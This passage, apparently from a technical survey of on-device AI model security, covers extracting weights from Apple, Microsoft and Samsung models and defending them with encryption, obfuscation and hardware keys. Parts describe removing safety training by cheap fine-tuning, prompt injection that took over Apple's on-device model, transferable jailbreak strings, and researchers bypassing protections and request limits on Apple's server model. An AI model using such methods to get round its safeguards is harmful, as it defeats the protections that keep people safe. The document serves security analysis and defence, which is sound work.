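Apple's largest on-device model has since grown. The 2026 generation includes another 3-billion-parameter model and AFM 3 Core Advanced, which has 20 billion parameters and runs on Apple's most capable chips. According to Apple, the device keeps the full model in flash storage and uses 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. For each prompt, a small part of the model selects which groups of weights to load into working memory, and it can change the selection while the model generates the answer.

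With this design, a single search of memory would turn up the shared weights and only those groups loaded for that prompt, so an attacker would need many different prompts to collect the rest. The stored file contains all the weights. At the 2 bits per weight that Apple used in 2025, it would take up about 5 gigabytes, which is easy to copy. Protecting the stored file therefore matters more for this model than for one that loads all its weights at once.

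### Access to Apple's server model

Apple sends requests that are too hard for the device to a larger model on its own servers, in a system called Private Cloud Compute. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found that a Mac in 2025 did its own proofreading and rewriting but used the server to summarize a text or turn it into a table. The server model's weights never reach the Mac. Apple provides no general chat window for this model and no interface for other companies' apps.

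On a Mac they owned, the researchers switched off two system protections that stop unapproved programs from contacting the service, then wrote a chat program that sent it their own questions. From December 2025 to early March 2026, they used this access to test the model on standard benchmarks. The work became public in May 2026, almost two years after Apple announced the system. The researchers recovered no weights, and the work's title refers only to unlocking access.

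Sending requests to a model can still help someone imitate it, so limits on requests matter. Each device gets a long-lived token for using the service, and one token allowed about 1,000 requests a day. A separate check could suspend a token for a month or two, and researchers once triggered it with only 400 consecutive requests in a day. They got around these limits by obtaining up to six tokens from each of several lab devices, which allowed at most about 6,000 requests a day per device. An attacker with a model on their own phone may face no such limit.

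Dittmar and colleagues also found that some checks were weaker than Apple's documentation had suggested. The server accepted supposedly one-time tokens two to five times, and it did not verify the signature on long-lived tokens. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

### Phi Silica and Samsung's models

Microsoft's equivalent is Phi Silica, a language model built into Windows. Microsoft's *Phi Silica, small but mighty on-device SLM* (December 2024) introduced its design. At the time, the model ran on Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows computers with a dedicated AI accelerator. Microsoft says new versions install automatically through Windows Update, and it has also released a build for machines with AMD chips.

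Developers call Phi Silica through Windows, in some cases only with a token from Microsoft, and can add their own adapters. Microsoft's tools for training these adapters include a way to submit jobs, which suggests that the training runs on a server and that developers do not need the base weights. Microsoft also describes the model as running inside the "trusted environment of the operating system". This differs from a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is isolated from the operating system.

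In 2026 Microsoft began offering the model on ordinary PCs with Nvidia graphics chips. Windows Latest (2026) reported in June that an app can prompt Windows Update to download the model to such PCs. Microsoft confirms that these PCs use the same weights as Copilot+ machines. A PC must load the weights into graphics memory to run the model. Many more people can therefore look for the weights, on hardware that researchers already know well.

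There is no known public report of anyone extracting Phi Silica's weights. The closest case is from 2024, when a user got Recall, a Windows feature that keeps a searchable history of the screen, working on hardware that Microsoft did not support, as described in Windows Central's *Windows 11 AI-powered Recall feature can run on unsupported PCs*. Running a feature on another machine is different from recovering a model's weights. The lack of reports is weak evidence that Phi Silica is well protected, because there may have been little reason to try extracting its weights. People who want a small Microsoft model can download other versions of Phi, although Microsoft's *Get started with Phi Silica* notes that those lack Phi Silica's tuning for AI accelerators.

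There is even less evidence about Samsung. Google says the Galaxy S24 series was among the first phones with Gemini Nano in 2024, so a language model found on a Samsung phone may be Google's. Samsung has its own model family, Gauss, but PhoneArena says the company has never explicitly discussed it in connection with its phones. Bayton, which catalogs Android system apps, lists a Samsung package for running a language model offline, with versions from 4.8 megabytes to 3.2 gigabytes. The smallest cannot contain a useful language model, so some versions presumably get their weights separately.

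People can get a Samsung model package without a Samsung phone. The public download site APKMirror has a page for one, *Samsung Vision Model 2.1.09.15* (2025), and also lists a 1.6-gigabyte version of it from June 2026. The listing does not show whether the weights are readable, and there appears to be no report of anyone extracting weights from this package or from Samsung's language model.

### The cases by date

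Both 2024 cases came from test versions. A developer who adds protection only at the official launch may be too late, because anyone who joins the test can keep a copy. The dates below are when each finding became public, so the gaps since release are upper limits on how long the work took.

| Public since | What outsiders obtained | Protection in the way | Time since release | Company's response | Evidence |
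|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Gemini Nano's compressed weights, running outside Chrome | None apparent | Still in testing | None found; Google continued to ship the model | Repository only: Hugging Face |
| August 2024 | Instructions to Apple's model | None | Still in testing | None found | Reddit post, with files examined by The Verge |
| June 2025 | Apple's safety rules | Encryption with a key the owner could retrieve | About a year after the announcement | None found | Repository only: BlueFalconHD |
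| September 2025 | SafetyCore's compressed weights and a close 32-bit reconstruction | None on the file | Ten months | None found | Research paper: Guyomard and colleagues |
| May 2026 | AICore configuration files | Encryption | Experimental version | None found | Consultancy's own account: Resoneo |
| May 2026 | Access to Apple's server model | System protections and limited tokens | Almost two years after the announcement | Clarified its documentation | Research paper: Dittmar and colleagues |
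| November 2026 | Readable weights from Apple's small models, some at full precision | A compiled format for most models | Varies by model | Declined three reports on other flaws | Research paper: *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* |

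## Working out what an attacker can do with an extracted model

A developer who learns that a model can leak still has to decide how much that matters. A copied photo filter may cost its owner a few license fees, while a copied spam filter lets every spammer test messages in private. An assessor can check the possible harms in this order:

| Harm | What the attacker needs besides the weights | What to check first |
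|---|---|---|
| Reuse without payment | The input format and the meaning of the outputs | Whether the model differs from a public one |
| Inputs crafted to fool the model | A way to put an input in front of someone else's copy | Whether anyone gains from a wrong answer |
| Tampered copies | A way to get an altered app onto someone else's device | Whether the app verifies its model before loading it |
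| Recovery of training data | A model that memorized some of it | Whether the training data included anything private |
| Removal of safety behavior | Some computing power and example answers | What the model could help with if it never refused |
| Attacks on a larger relative | Access to the larger model | How much the two models have in common |

### Reuse without payment

*Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes AppLock, an app with about a million downloads that used a closed model from the company Sensory to tell a live face from a photo. Nothing checked who was using the model, so an attacker could have copied it and its software library to build another face detection app, though the paper does not report that anyone did.

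A copied classifier returns numbers, and the thief has to find out what they mean, but this is often easy. In Deng and colleagues' sample, 483 of 960 model files had a list of labels in the same folder.

Theft of this kind is hard to recognize from outside. In *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) found seven pairs of identical models in different apps but could not tell whether the developers had used the same public model or copied each other. The clearest case outside the laboratory is the copy of Gemini Nano that someone posted with instructions for running it, though this shows copying, not lost revenue.

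### How the weights help an attacker fool a model

During training, software calculates how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker with the weights can run the same calculation on the input. It gives the effect of each pixel on the error, and the attacker moves every pixel a little in the direction that makes the error larger. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, is

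x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where x is the original input, y is its correct label, θ is the weights and J is the error. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists the slope of the error for each number in x, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. The attacker chooses ε, the size of the change to each pixel, small enough that people won't notice.

Take a toy filter for pictures of four pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. It calculates a score

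s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄ + 0.5

and blocks the picture if s is above 0. The picture (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3) scores 0.4. The usual conversion to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−s), makes the filter 60% confident that it should block the picture. If blocking is correct, the error is J = −log p, and its gradient is

(p − 1) × (2, −3, 1, −2) ≈ (−0.8, 1.2, −0.4, 0.8).

With ε = 0.1, the attacker darkens the first and third pixels by 0.1 and brightens the other two. The new picture, (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4), scores −0.4, and the filter lets it through.

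Someone without the weights could guess. There are 16 ways to brighten or darken four pixels by 0.1, and four of them bring the score down to 0 or below, which gets the picture past the filter. Guessing stops working on pictures of normal size. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a filter gives each of them a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker changes each by 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. If every change is in the right direction, the score moves by

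150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9.

If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.015.

In a deep network, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. An attacker who can only query the model has to estimate the gradient from the model's outputs, which can take thousands of queries per picture.

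Model files for phones usually leave out the operations needed to calculate gradients, but an attacker can often convert a file into a form that supports gradient calculation. This doesn't require turning a TensorFlow Lite file back into the original TensorFlow model, which Deng and colleagues considered impossible in 2022 because rounding the weights loses information. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, a 2024 tool called REOM converted 92.6% of 244 TensorFlow Lite models from real apps into a PyTorch form that supports gradients. Attacks that used the gradients succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for attacks that did not. Developers therefore can't rely on a compressed, run-only format to protect against crafted inputs.

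### Crafted inputs against real apps

Huang, Hu and Chen attacked the models in ten Android apps and fooled all ten, without calculating gradients on the apps' own models. They extracted each model, found the public model it most resembled, altered pictures to fool the public model and tried those pictures on the app's model. Many apps are vulnerable to this method because developers often adapt public models. Of 85 distinct models in the sample, 43 shared more than 80% of their structure with a public one.

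The result of ten out of ten overstates the attack's success, because it means only that each model misclassified at least one altered picture. The researchers had ten pictures per model and altered them with 11 different methods. On average, 23% of the altered pictures were misclassified, compared with 7% when the researchers used a randomly chosen public model instead. The average was 4% for a model that judged whether fruit had gone bad and 57% for a skin cancer model that was 98% similar to its public ancestor.

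Deng and colleagues tested a larger sample and used a stricter standard, counting a model as defeated only if an attack method worked on at least 80% of the test pictures. Standard methods defeated 16 of 245 distinct models (6.53%). This low figure is a poor measure of the models' robustness, because for most of them the attack software lacked basic information, such as how the app prepared a picture and what each output meant. Once the researchers had worked this out from the apps' code and adapted their methods, they defeated 116 models (47.35%).

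In that study, the attacks defeated 96 of the 177 models that anyone could read (54%), but only 20 of the 68 that were encrypted or in a closed format (29%). Rounding the weights also lowered success rates, by 5–10%. An attacker today would probably do better, because more than half of the 245 models were in TensorFlow Lite format and the study came out before REOM.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues object that attackers rarely control what goes into a model on somebody else's phone. This objection is convincing for a skin cancer app, whose user takes the picture, but less so for models that judge material from strangers. Deng and colleagues found the same nudity filter in 19 social and video apps and altered a picture of a dog so that the filter classed it as unsuitable. The same approach could get unwanted pictures past a recipient's filter. They also attacked the traffic-light model in a dash-cam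 app with about a million downloads. Eight of ten crafted images fooled it, and an attacker could display such an image on the back of a car.

Text messages are the clearest example because the sender writes the input. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* reports tests in which inserting invisible characters changed how Apple's best-performing message filter classified messages in 13 of 20 cases. This doesn't require the weights, but a spammer with a copy of the filter can test any number of messages before sending one. All these results come from researchers' tests, not from attacks on users.

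Developers have few tested defenses to choose from. About a third of the attack papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed cover adversarial attacks, but none of the defense papers addresses them. Deng and colleagues retrained some of 20 randomly selected app models on altered pictures, which made 37.5% of the attacks fail on average.

### NeuralHash

The best-known attack on a model extracted from a device targeted Apple's NeuralHash and began outside research labs. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known child sexual abuse material before uploading them to iCloud. NeuralHash would reduce each photo to a 96-bit fingerprint, or hash, and the phone would compare it with an encrypted database of hashes of known images. NeuralHash was supposed to give resized or recompressed copies of a photo the same hash, and to give different photos different hashes.

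MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reports that a developer using the name Asuhariet Yvgar found NeuralHash in the already released iOS 14.3, rebuilt it in Python and published the details on August 18. Within hours, according to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), someone claimed to have made two different images with the same hash. An attacker might use such a collision to send people harmless-looking pictures that the system would flag as abuse material.

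Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the final one, and that it had intended researchers to inspect the algorithm. It also said that an account needed 30 matches before anything happened, after which a second, private hashing algorithm on Apple's servers would check the matches and people would review the results. Educated Guesswork quotes Apple's explanation that it chose the second hash to reject images altered to fool the first.

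Outside experts disagreed about how much the collision mattered. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. Nicholas Weaver, another researcher, thought attackers could do no more than "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images", since they would also need hashes from the database and have to get past human reviewers. They could both be right, because the extraction had defeated only the stage that ran on the phone. Protection against false accusations now depended on the reviewers and on keeping the server's model secret.

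In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) took the model from a Mac and measured how reliably they could force collisions. They used the hashes of 20,580 dog photos as a stand-in for the secret database. They then tried to alter each of 10,000 other pictures to match the closest hash in that set exactly, and succeeded with 90.81% of them. Matching one particular hash would be harder. They could also alter every picture so that its hash changed, even when they required more than half of the hash's bits to change. Ordinary photo edits often changed the hash too, so an attacker would not always need the weights to avoid detection.

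Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, tried similar attacks without using the weights, on 100 pictures with up to 5,000 queries per picture. They never matched a chosen hash to within 10% of its bits. Their best method changed more than 30% of the bits in a picture's hash in 28% of cases. The gap between the two studies' results is very large, but it isn't an exact measure of the value of the weights because the studies set different limits on how much a picture could change.

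Researchers also tested whether a hash reveals the photo it was made from. Struppek and colleagues trained a classifier to guess from a picture's hash which of 1,000 possible subjects it showed. The classifier was right 4.34% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) presents a method for generating an approximate picture from a NeuralHash. Madden and colleagues were more skeptical because their own reconstructions of faces did not make the person recognizable.

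The one benefit of the extraction was that outsiders could test Apple's claims about accidental matches. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) compared 1.43 million pictures, or about a trillion pairs (the post gives two trillion because it counts each pair twice). It found two pairs of unrelated pictures with the same hash; one pair showed a nail and a ski. The author concluded that Apple's stated error rate was plausible.

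Apple confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped the plan. In a later letter, summarized in TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023), it said it had concluded that scanning could create new ways to attack users and lead to wider surveillance. Because the system never launched, attackers could not use the collisions to frame anyone.

### Tampered copies

An attacker can also alter a model and pass it on. DeepPayload, an attack published in 2021, adds a small branch to a model that detects a trigger, such as a particular object in the picture, and changes the model's answer. Without the trigger, the model behaves as before. The attacker doesn't need the training data or have to retrain the original model. The paper reports that the branch detected its trigger up to 93.5% of the time and that the method worked on 54 of 116 Android apps.

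Typhon is an attack that changes a model's weights but not its structure. Huang, Zheng and colleagues call it the first practical attack of this kind against on-device models. It converts a run-only model to an editable form, calculates new values for selected weights without training, and writes them in. The altered model can perform badly, or it can contain a hidden trigger but answer ordinary inputs much as before. The hard part is finding which weights control the behavior the attacker wants to change.

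Both attacks require the victim to install the altered app, perhaps from an unofficial store. Neither survey describes this happening to real users. A developer can make these attacks harder by having the app compare its model with a stored checksum before loading it, which would catch a change to even one weight. Deng and colleagues found only three cases of such a check. A capable attacker may remove the check when altering the model, so the app itself also needs protection against modification.

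Keeping the weights secret does not prevent all tampering. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe another attack, which changes how an app prepares pictures before the model receives them. It worked on 81.56% of 320 apps and required no knowledge of the model.

### Recovery of training data

Models can memorize parts of their training data. A common test, membership inference, estimates whether an example was in the training data from the model's error on it, which tends to be smaller for examples the model trained on. An attacker with the weights can calculate this error exactly for any example, as often as they like.

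There is little evidence of training data being recovered from models taken from apps. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite two studies of data recovery on devices, but neither attacked an extracted app model. In one, a server identified which user a sample of movement data came from, with up to 92% accuracy, while the users' devices were training a shared model. The other study reconstructed pictures from the intermediate results that a phone sends to a server when the two share the work of running a model. This exposes what a user has just put into the model rather than the data used to train it.

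The risk is better established for language models. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of memorized passages from GPT-2, some with names and phone numbers. They generated large amounts of text and picked out the passages most likely to be memorized. A developer who has trained a model or an adapter on customers' messages or medical records should run such tests before shipping it. This harm can be a low priority for a model trained only on public pictures.

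### Removal of safety behavior

A language model on a phone usually has two kinds of safeguard: training that teaches it to refuse some requests, and separate filters that check what goes in and comes out. In CyCraft's *A First Look*, a June 2025 test of Apple's on-device model, the two together blocked 70.4% of 196 attempts to override the model's instructions. Anyone who runs extracted weights in their own software avoids the filters and faces only the trained refusals.

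An attacker can cheaply remove a model's refusals with further training. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did this with one graphics chip and less than $200, on a model more than 20 times the size of Apple's 3-billion-parameter one. Hobbyists regularly share models that no longer refuse harmful requests, though these are versions of models whose developers published the weights. The damage an extracted model could do without its refusals depends on what information it can provide, and a small model that summarizes messages would give an attacker little beyond what people can already download.

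A copy could be more dangerous if used to prepare attacks on other people's phones. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* describes an attack in which text from an outsider takes control of Apple's on-device model, bypassing both the filters and the model's own safeguards. It worked on 76 of 100 random prompts. RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million customers were using vulnerable apps, where an attacker might manipulate any data the app let the model reach. Fox News reports that the researchers told Apple in October 2025 and that Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. Someone with the weights could use gradients to search for text that works, with no limit on attempts and without Apple seeing the failures. RSAC's attack is not evidence that extraction makes such attacks easier, because it arrives through the model's ordinary input.

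### Attacks that carry over to a larger model

Companies often ship a small model on devices and keep a larger, related one on their servers. If the two respond to inputs in similar ways, an attacker can use the small one to develop attacks on the large one. Huang, Hu and Chen's results with image models support this. The more closely an app's model resembled the public one, the more often an attack carried over, with a correlation of 0.93 across the ten models.

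Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, showed that attacks on language models can also carry over from one model to another. They used the weights of small open models to find strings of text that stopped the models refusing, then added the strings to requests sent to commercial chatbots. The strings worked on most requests to GPT-3.5 but on only about 2% of those to Claude 2. One possible reason is that the small models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. A device model that a company trains on the answers of its own larger model would have a similar connection to that larger model.

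Those chatbots are long out of date, and the experiment did not compare small and large models from the same company. Rounding may also keep some attacks from transferring, since Deng and colleagues found that pictures crafted on full-precision models often failed on compressed versions. The developer can test this better than any outsider because it has both models. It can craft attacks on the exact compressed file it plans to ship and count how many work on the server model.

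## Encrypting and obfuscating the model file

A developer who expects real harm from a leaked copy can add several protections in software alone. The easiest is to rename the model file, which Fritz AI's *Protecting Core ML Models* suggested before Apple offered anything better. A new name hides the file from a search for the usual extensions, but the format's standard reader can still open it.

Encryption stops that reader from working. Good ciphers are freely available, so nearly all the difficulty is in getting the key to the app without also giving it to the phone's owner.

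### Core ML, step by step

Core ML is Apple's long-standing framework for running models inside apps. Apple added encryption to it in 2020, and a talk for developers, Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020), goes through the process:

1. The developer requests a key in Xcode, Apple's programming tool. Apple's servers generate the key, store it and send a copy back to Xcode, which saves it next to the model. Apple suggests that the team share this copy through a secure store.
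2. Xcode compiles the model into the form that devices run, then encrypts the result. The developer can put it in the app or have Apple deliver it separately.
3. When the app first loads the model, the phone's operating system fetches the key from Apple's servers and stores it. Later loads need no connection.
4. Core ML decrypts the model into memory. The file on disk stays encrypted.

Apple therefore has the key, and so does anyone on the developer's team who can open the key file. The phone's owner is never shown the key, but the phone holds it and, while the model is in use, the unencrypted weights. Xcode encrypts a bundled model once, when it builds the app, so every copy of that build presumably uses the same key.

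Pastuszak (2026), in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, tested this encryption. It uses AES-128, a common standard, and FairPlay, Apple's digital rights management system, handles the key. Pastuszak worked out how Core ML arranges the encrypted file and what information a request for the key contains, but couldn't recover the key needed to decrypt the weights because FairPlay's code was so heavily obfuscated. Pastuszak could still run the model on other inputs by attaching a debugger to the running app. Pastuszak doesn't report searching the app's memory, where Sun and colleagues found decrypted weights on Android.

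Apple's model encryption also makes an app depend on Apple's servers, so an app that cannot work without its model needs a fallback. In *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access*, a question on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked whether a phone could get the key at installation, while the user was sure to be online. The reply was that the phone fetches the key only when the app loads the model. In July 2025 the key service itself seems to have failed. In another thread, *ML models failed to decrypt and load*, developers reported that released apps suddenly could not get their keys. One team said that the error affected all its users and was gone the next day, which is hard to reconcile with Apple's statement that a device never has to fetch a key twice.

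The future of Core ML's model encryption is unclear. Apple's *Core ML* documentation still lists the feature, but Apple now tells developers to use Core AI, a framework introduced in 2026, for anything new involving neural networks. The topic list in Apple's *Core AI* documentation has no entry for encryption, and *Integrating on-device AI models in your app with Core AI*, which explains how to bundle or download a model, doesn't mention it either. Core AI may still support encryption, but a developer planning to ship a new language model on iPhones should find out before relying on it.

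### What Android developers build themselves

Android appears to have no equivalent service, so developers assemble one from general-purpose parts. Cossack Labs' *Protecting ML models running on edge devices and mobile apps*, a guide from a security company that sells such work, describes a typical design. The server encrypts each model with a separate key. The app creates a temporary public and private key pair and sends the public key to the server. The server uses it to encrypt the model's key, then sends back the encrypted key and a download link that expires after about five minutes. The app recovers the model's key with its private key and decrypts the model. It then encrypts the model again with a new random key, which it puts in the phone's key storage.

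| | Core ML encryption | The design Cossack Labs describes |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the model's key | Apple's servers | The developer's server |
| Who depends on the same key | Apparently every user of a build | One user, if the server prepares a separate copy for each |
| What handles the key on the phone | The operating system | The app |
| Where the readable model appears | In memory, during use | In memory, on delivery and during use |
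| Who has to keep the key service running | Apple | The developer |

The third row matters most for security. In the second design, someone who controls the app on their own phone can watch it recover the model's key, whereas Pastuszak could not extract the key from Apple's system. The second design has the advantage of letting the developer decide who gets a model. Before sending one, the developer's server can use Google's Play Integrity or Apple's App Attest to check that the app came from the official store and that the phone shows no signs of tampering.

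Cossack Labs also recommends making the app itself harder to study, for example by having it detect debuggers and rooted or jailbroken phones. It concedes that a persistent attacker can get around these checks by altering the app or changing its behavior as it runs. The server can also watch for signs of a suspicious account, such as repeated downloads of the model, frequent changes of device, and calls to decoy functions that no genuine user would trigger. Cossack Labs suggests restricting high-risk accounts and having the app delete its model. This works against an attacker who is still trying to extract the weights, but not against one who has already copied them elsewhere.

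### How developers give the key away

The worst mistake is to store the key in the app. Anyone who has the app then has the encrypted model and the means to decrypt it. Developers easily make this mistake because many frameworks leave them to handle the key. *Encrypt a model*, the Unity game engine's guide, has developers supply their own. Knowledge Space's *ONNX Model Protection* (2026), a set of anonymous notes, says Microsoft has no plans to build encryption into ONNX Runtime, its widely used software for running models. Splitting or disguising the key helps a little, but the app still has to reconstruct it to decrypt the model.

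Sending the key from a server avoids that problem, but if all users share one key, anyone who captures it can decrypt every user's file. An AES-128 key is only 16 bytes long, so it is much easier to pass around than a language model of several gigabytes. If each user has a separate key, a captured key opens only one copy, and an attacker who wants to share the model has to distribute the decrypted weights rather than the key. Separate keys also let the developer cut off one account without breaking the app for the others.

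A third mistake is to leave a readable copy on the disk. Some software can load a model only from a file, so the app decrypts the model into a temporary file and may never delete it. Other apps unpack a download before encrypting it and leave the unencrypted original behind. According to Knowledge Space, ONNX Runtime can load a model directly from memory, which makes the temporary file unnecessary.

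Caches are easy to overlook because the framework creates them. Core AI adapts each model to the phone's chip. Because this can take a while, it caches the result. Apple's example code also loads the original model from a file. A developer who adds their own encryption to a Core AI model should therefore check both the cache and the original file for readable weights.

### Disguising the model

Obfuscation changes the model so that a copy is harder to understand. The 2026 survey by Huang, Zheng and colleagues covers ModelObfuscator, a tool that renames layers, stores the weights outside their usual places, disguises the model's structure, and adds false connections and extra layers. The model's output has to stay the same, so the additions must cancel out or do nothing.

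A toy model with two weights shows how a disguise can work:

h = max(0, 4x), y = 3h.

For x = 2, h is 8 and y is 24. Now multiply the first weight by 5 and divide the second by 5:

h = max(0, 20x), y = 0.6h.

For x = 2, h is now 40, but y is still 24. The two versions give the same y for every x, although neither 20 nor 0.6 is one of the developer's weights.

The example also shows the limits of obfuscation. A thief can copy 20 and 0.6 and run the disguised model as it is. Someone can also still craft inputs to fool the model, because the gradient is the same as before, with y rising by 12 for each unit of x when x is positive. Obfuscation does confuse automatic tools and make it harder to compare the model with a public one. It can also tie the model to custom code, which the thief then has to copy.

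ModelObfuscator slowed models by only about 1%, but it used about 20% more memory and added 3.2 to 59.8 megabytes to the app. Its creators later found that an attacker could recover the hidden information by watching the model run. Their next tool, DynaMO, combines operations at random and transforms the weights so that paired operations must run together to produce the correct values. It cut weight extraction from 98.76% to 52.52% and used 28.1% more memory. Huang, Zheng and colleagues see this as a general problem, because a disguised model must still calculate the original function for legitimate users, and an attacker can study it while it runs.

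### Compiled models and NeuroDeX

A developer can also get rid of the model file by using a deep learning compiler, which turns the model into a machine-code program with the weights built in. A tool called CustomDLCoder similarly generates C or C++ code. Either way, there is no model file to find or to open with a standard model reader.

*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can recover a model that has been compiled into machine code. The tool first uses an ordinary decompiler to turn the machine code back into rough source code. A language model, GPT-4o in most of the tests, then identifies the operation each function performs. Finally, the tool runs the program and monitors its memory to find the weights and work out how the operations connect. Any valid input works, because these models perform the same sequence of operations for every picture.

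Much of the missing information follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a convolution, a common operation in image models, reads 18,432 weights, produces 64 output channels and uses filters of 3 by 3. The number of input channels must be

18,432 / (64 × 3 × 3) = 32.

Similarly, code that repeatedly multiplies by 0.020408, which is 1/49, is probably averaging over 7-by-7 squares. The language model sometimes got such details wrong. In one case it took 0.00591716, which is 1/169, to mean 17-by-17 squares instead of 13-by-13.

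Li and colleagues tested the tool on 96 programs, which they had compiled from 12 common models using different versions and optimization settings of two compilers, TVM and GLOW. Some of the programs were for Arm processors, the type in most phones. The tool correctly identified 99.22% of operations for TVM and 97.62% for GLOW. In 88 of the programs, the compiler had not quantized the model, and the recovered versions of these models were nearly identical to the originals once the researchers had corrected the errors. The tool could fix some errors by itself, but half of the mistakes in identifying operations required someone to check the code by hand.

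The other eight programs contained quantized models, which are more typical of phones. The recovered models matched the originals' top answer 72% of the time on average. Agreement was at least 73% when the compiler had rounded the weights with the more precise method, but as low as 26.4% with the simpler one. To recover models that used the more precise method, the tool collected answers from the program and trained a small number of missing scaling factors. When the researchers instead trained a model with the same structure from scratch on the same 5,000 images, it agreed with the original at most 0.6% of the time.

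The researchers had compiled these standard models themselves, without further protection. Li and colleagues expect that obfuscating the machine code could make their tool ineffective, but neither compiler offers obfuscation, which might also slow the model down. The results also depended on the language model, with GPT-4o mini identifying only 31% to 37% of GLOW operations in three test models, compared with 98% or more for GPT-4.1. Language models have improved a great deal since these 2025 results, so an attacker can probably do more now.

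Compilation does little to protect language models. Li and colleagues knew of no mature way to compile one into a standalone program. The software that runs language models usually loads the weights from a separate file, which still needs protection.

### Models that need a secret to work

An authorization scheme alters a model so that a copy performs badly without a secret. A simple version would add a table of secret numbers K to a layer's weights W and store only the sum. An extra branch in the model would then correct the result:

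y = (W + K)x − Kx = Wx.

An app that knows K gets the right answer, but a thief with only the stored weights calculates (W + K)x, which is useless if K is large enough.

MMGuard, an authorization scheme for Android apps, also adds branches that depend on a key. According to Huang, Zheng and colleagues, it derives the key from the digital signatures of the app and its owner, so the model shouldn't work in somebody else's app. When the app starts, MMGuard checks the model and stops if anyone has altered it. Automatic protection worked for 37 of 43 apps. Starting up took 50–69% longer, or about 449 milliseconds on average, but people may not notice the delay in an app that loads its model once.

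The weakness is that the app has to generate the key, check the model and restore the weights on the attacker's phone, where the attacker can watch or change each step. In the simple scheme above, someone who watches the layer in the genuine app sees the correct output Wx. If they can also choose x, they can read off each column of W by setting the matching entry of x to 1 and the rest to 0.

No one appears to have published a break of MMGuard, which may only mean that few people have tried. The closest evidence comes from attacks that work without extracting the secret. Ren and colleagues called models through the apps that contained them, and Pastuszak did the same with an encrypted Core ML model. Authorization does not prevent this, because the genuine app supplies the secret. Researchers have also broken schemes that keep the secret in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and disguise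 the weights outside it, in one case by comparing the disguised weights with those of a public model.

An attacker might also repair the model. NNSplitter alters 0.002% of a model's weights, which reduces a stolen copy's accuracy to 10%, and keeps the corrections in secure hardware. Changing so few weights is efficient, but it leaves the thief with almost all the original ones, and some further training might restore much of the lost accuracy. A developer considering such a scheme should check a copy's accuracy after retraining as well as immediately after the theft.

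### Is the delay worth paying for?

Software protection stops some attackers. *THEMIS*, the tool for marking models in released apps, has to extract a model, alter it and put it back. It succeeded with 327 of 403 apps and failed on the rest because they used unfamiliar decryption methods or were protected against repackaging. An attacker with an automatic tool would probably give up on such apps and take an easier model. Deng and colleagues' attacks also succeeded less often on encrypted or closed models than on readable ones.

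Protecting the model file can also help the developer in court. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, which is hard to argue if the file sits unprotected in a public app. But reverse engineering is not improper in itself under the act, so the developer also needs license terms that forbid it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, though it is unsettled whether model weights qualify for copyright.

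Spending much on software protection is hard to justify for a popular model that hobbyists would enjoy sharing, because one skilled person can defeat the protection for everyone by publishing the weights or a tool for extracting them. The case for spending is stronger for a specialized industrial model, since a rival who extracts it has good reason to keep it secret. The developer then faces one unlicensed competitor, which may still do serious harm, but the model does not become available to everyone.

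Nobody seems to have measured how long these protections delay a real attacker. Sun and colleagues made each of their extractions within two hours, which suggests that encryption alone often delays an attacker by less than a day. Li and colleagues timed the main analysis on four compiled models and found that it took between 41 seconds and about 5 minutes. An earlier tool took between 93 seconds and 72 minutes for the same work. These times exclude the initial decompilation, the rebuilding of the model and, most importantly, the creation of the tool. They show that compilation provides little delay once somebody has a suitable tool, but they don't measure how long the first break takes.

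A delay is most useful when the model loses its value quickly. A few months may be enough for a spam filter that the developer replaces every quarter, provided that the method for extracting one version doesn't work on the next. Changing the protection with each release makes the same method less likely to work again, but takes more engineering. To estimate the delay for a particular app, a developer can hire a tester, hand over the release version without the source code, and record how long the tester takes to get a working copy of the model, though a more skilled attacker would need less time.

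## Tying keys and execution to the device's chip

Software protection fails on the owner's phone because the key and the decrypted weights both pass through memory that the owner can inspect. Phone chips contain areas that even the operating system cannot read, and almost any developer can keep a key there. Running the whole model in such an area protects it much better, but few companies other than phone makers can do this.

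### From a fused secret to a readable model

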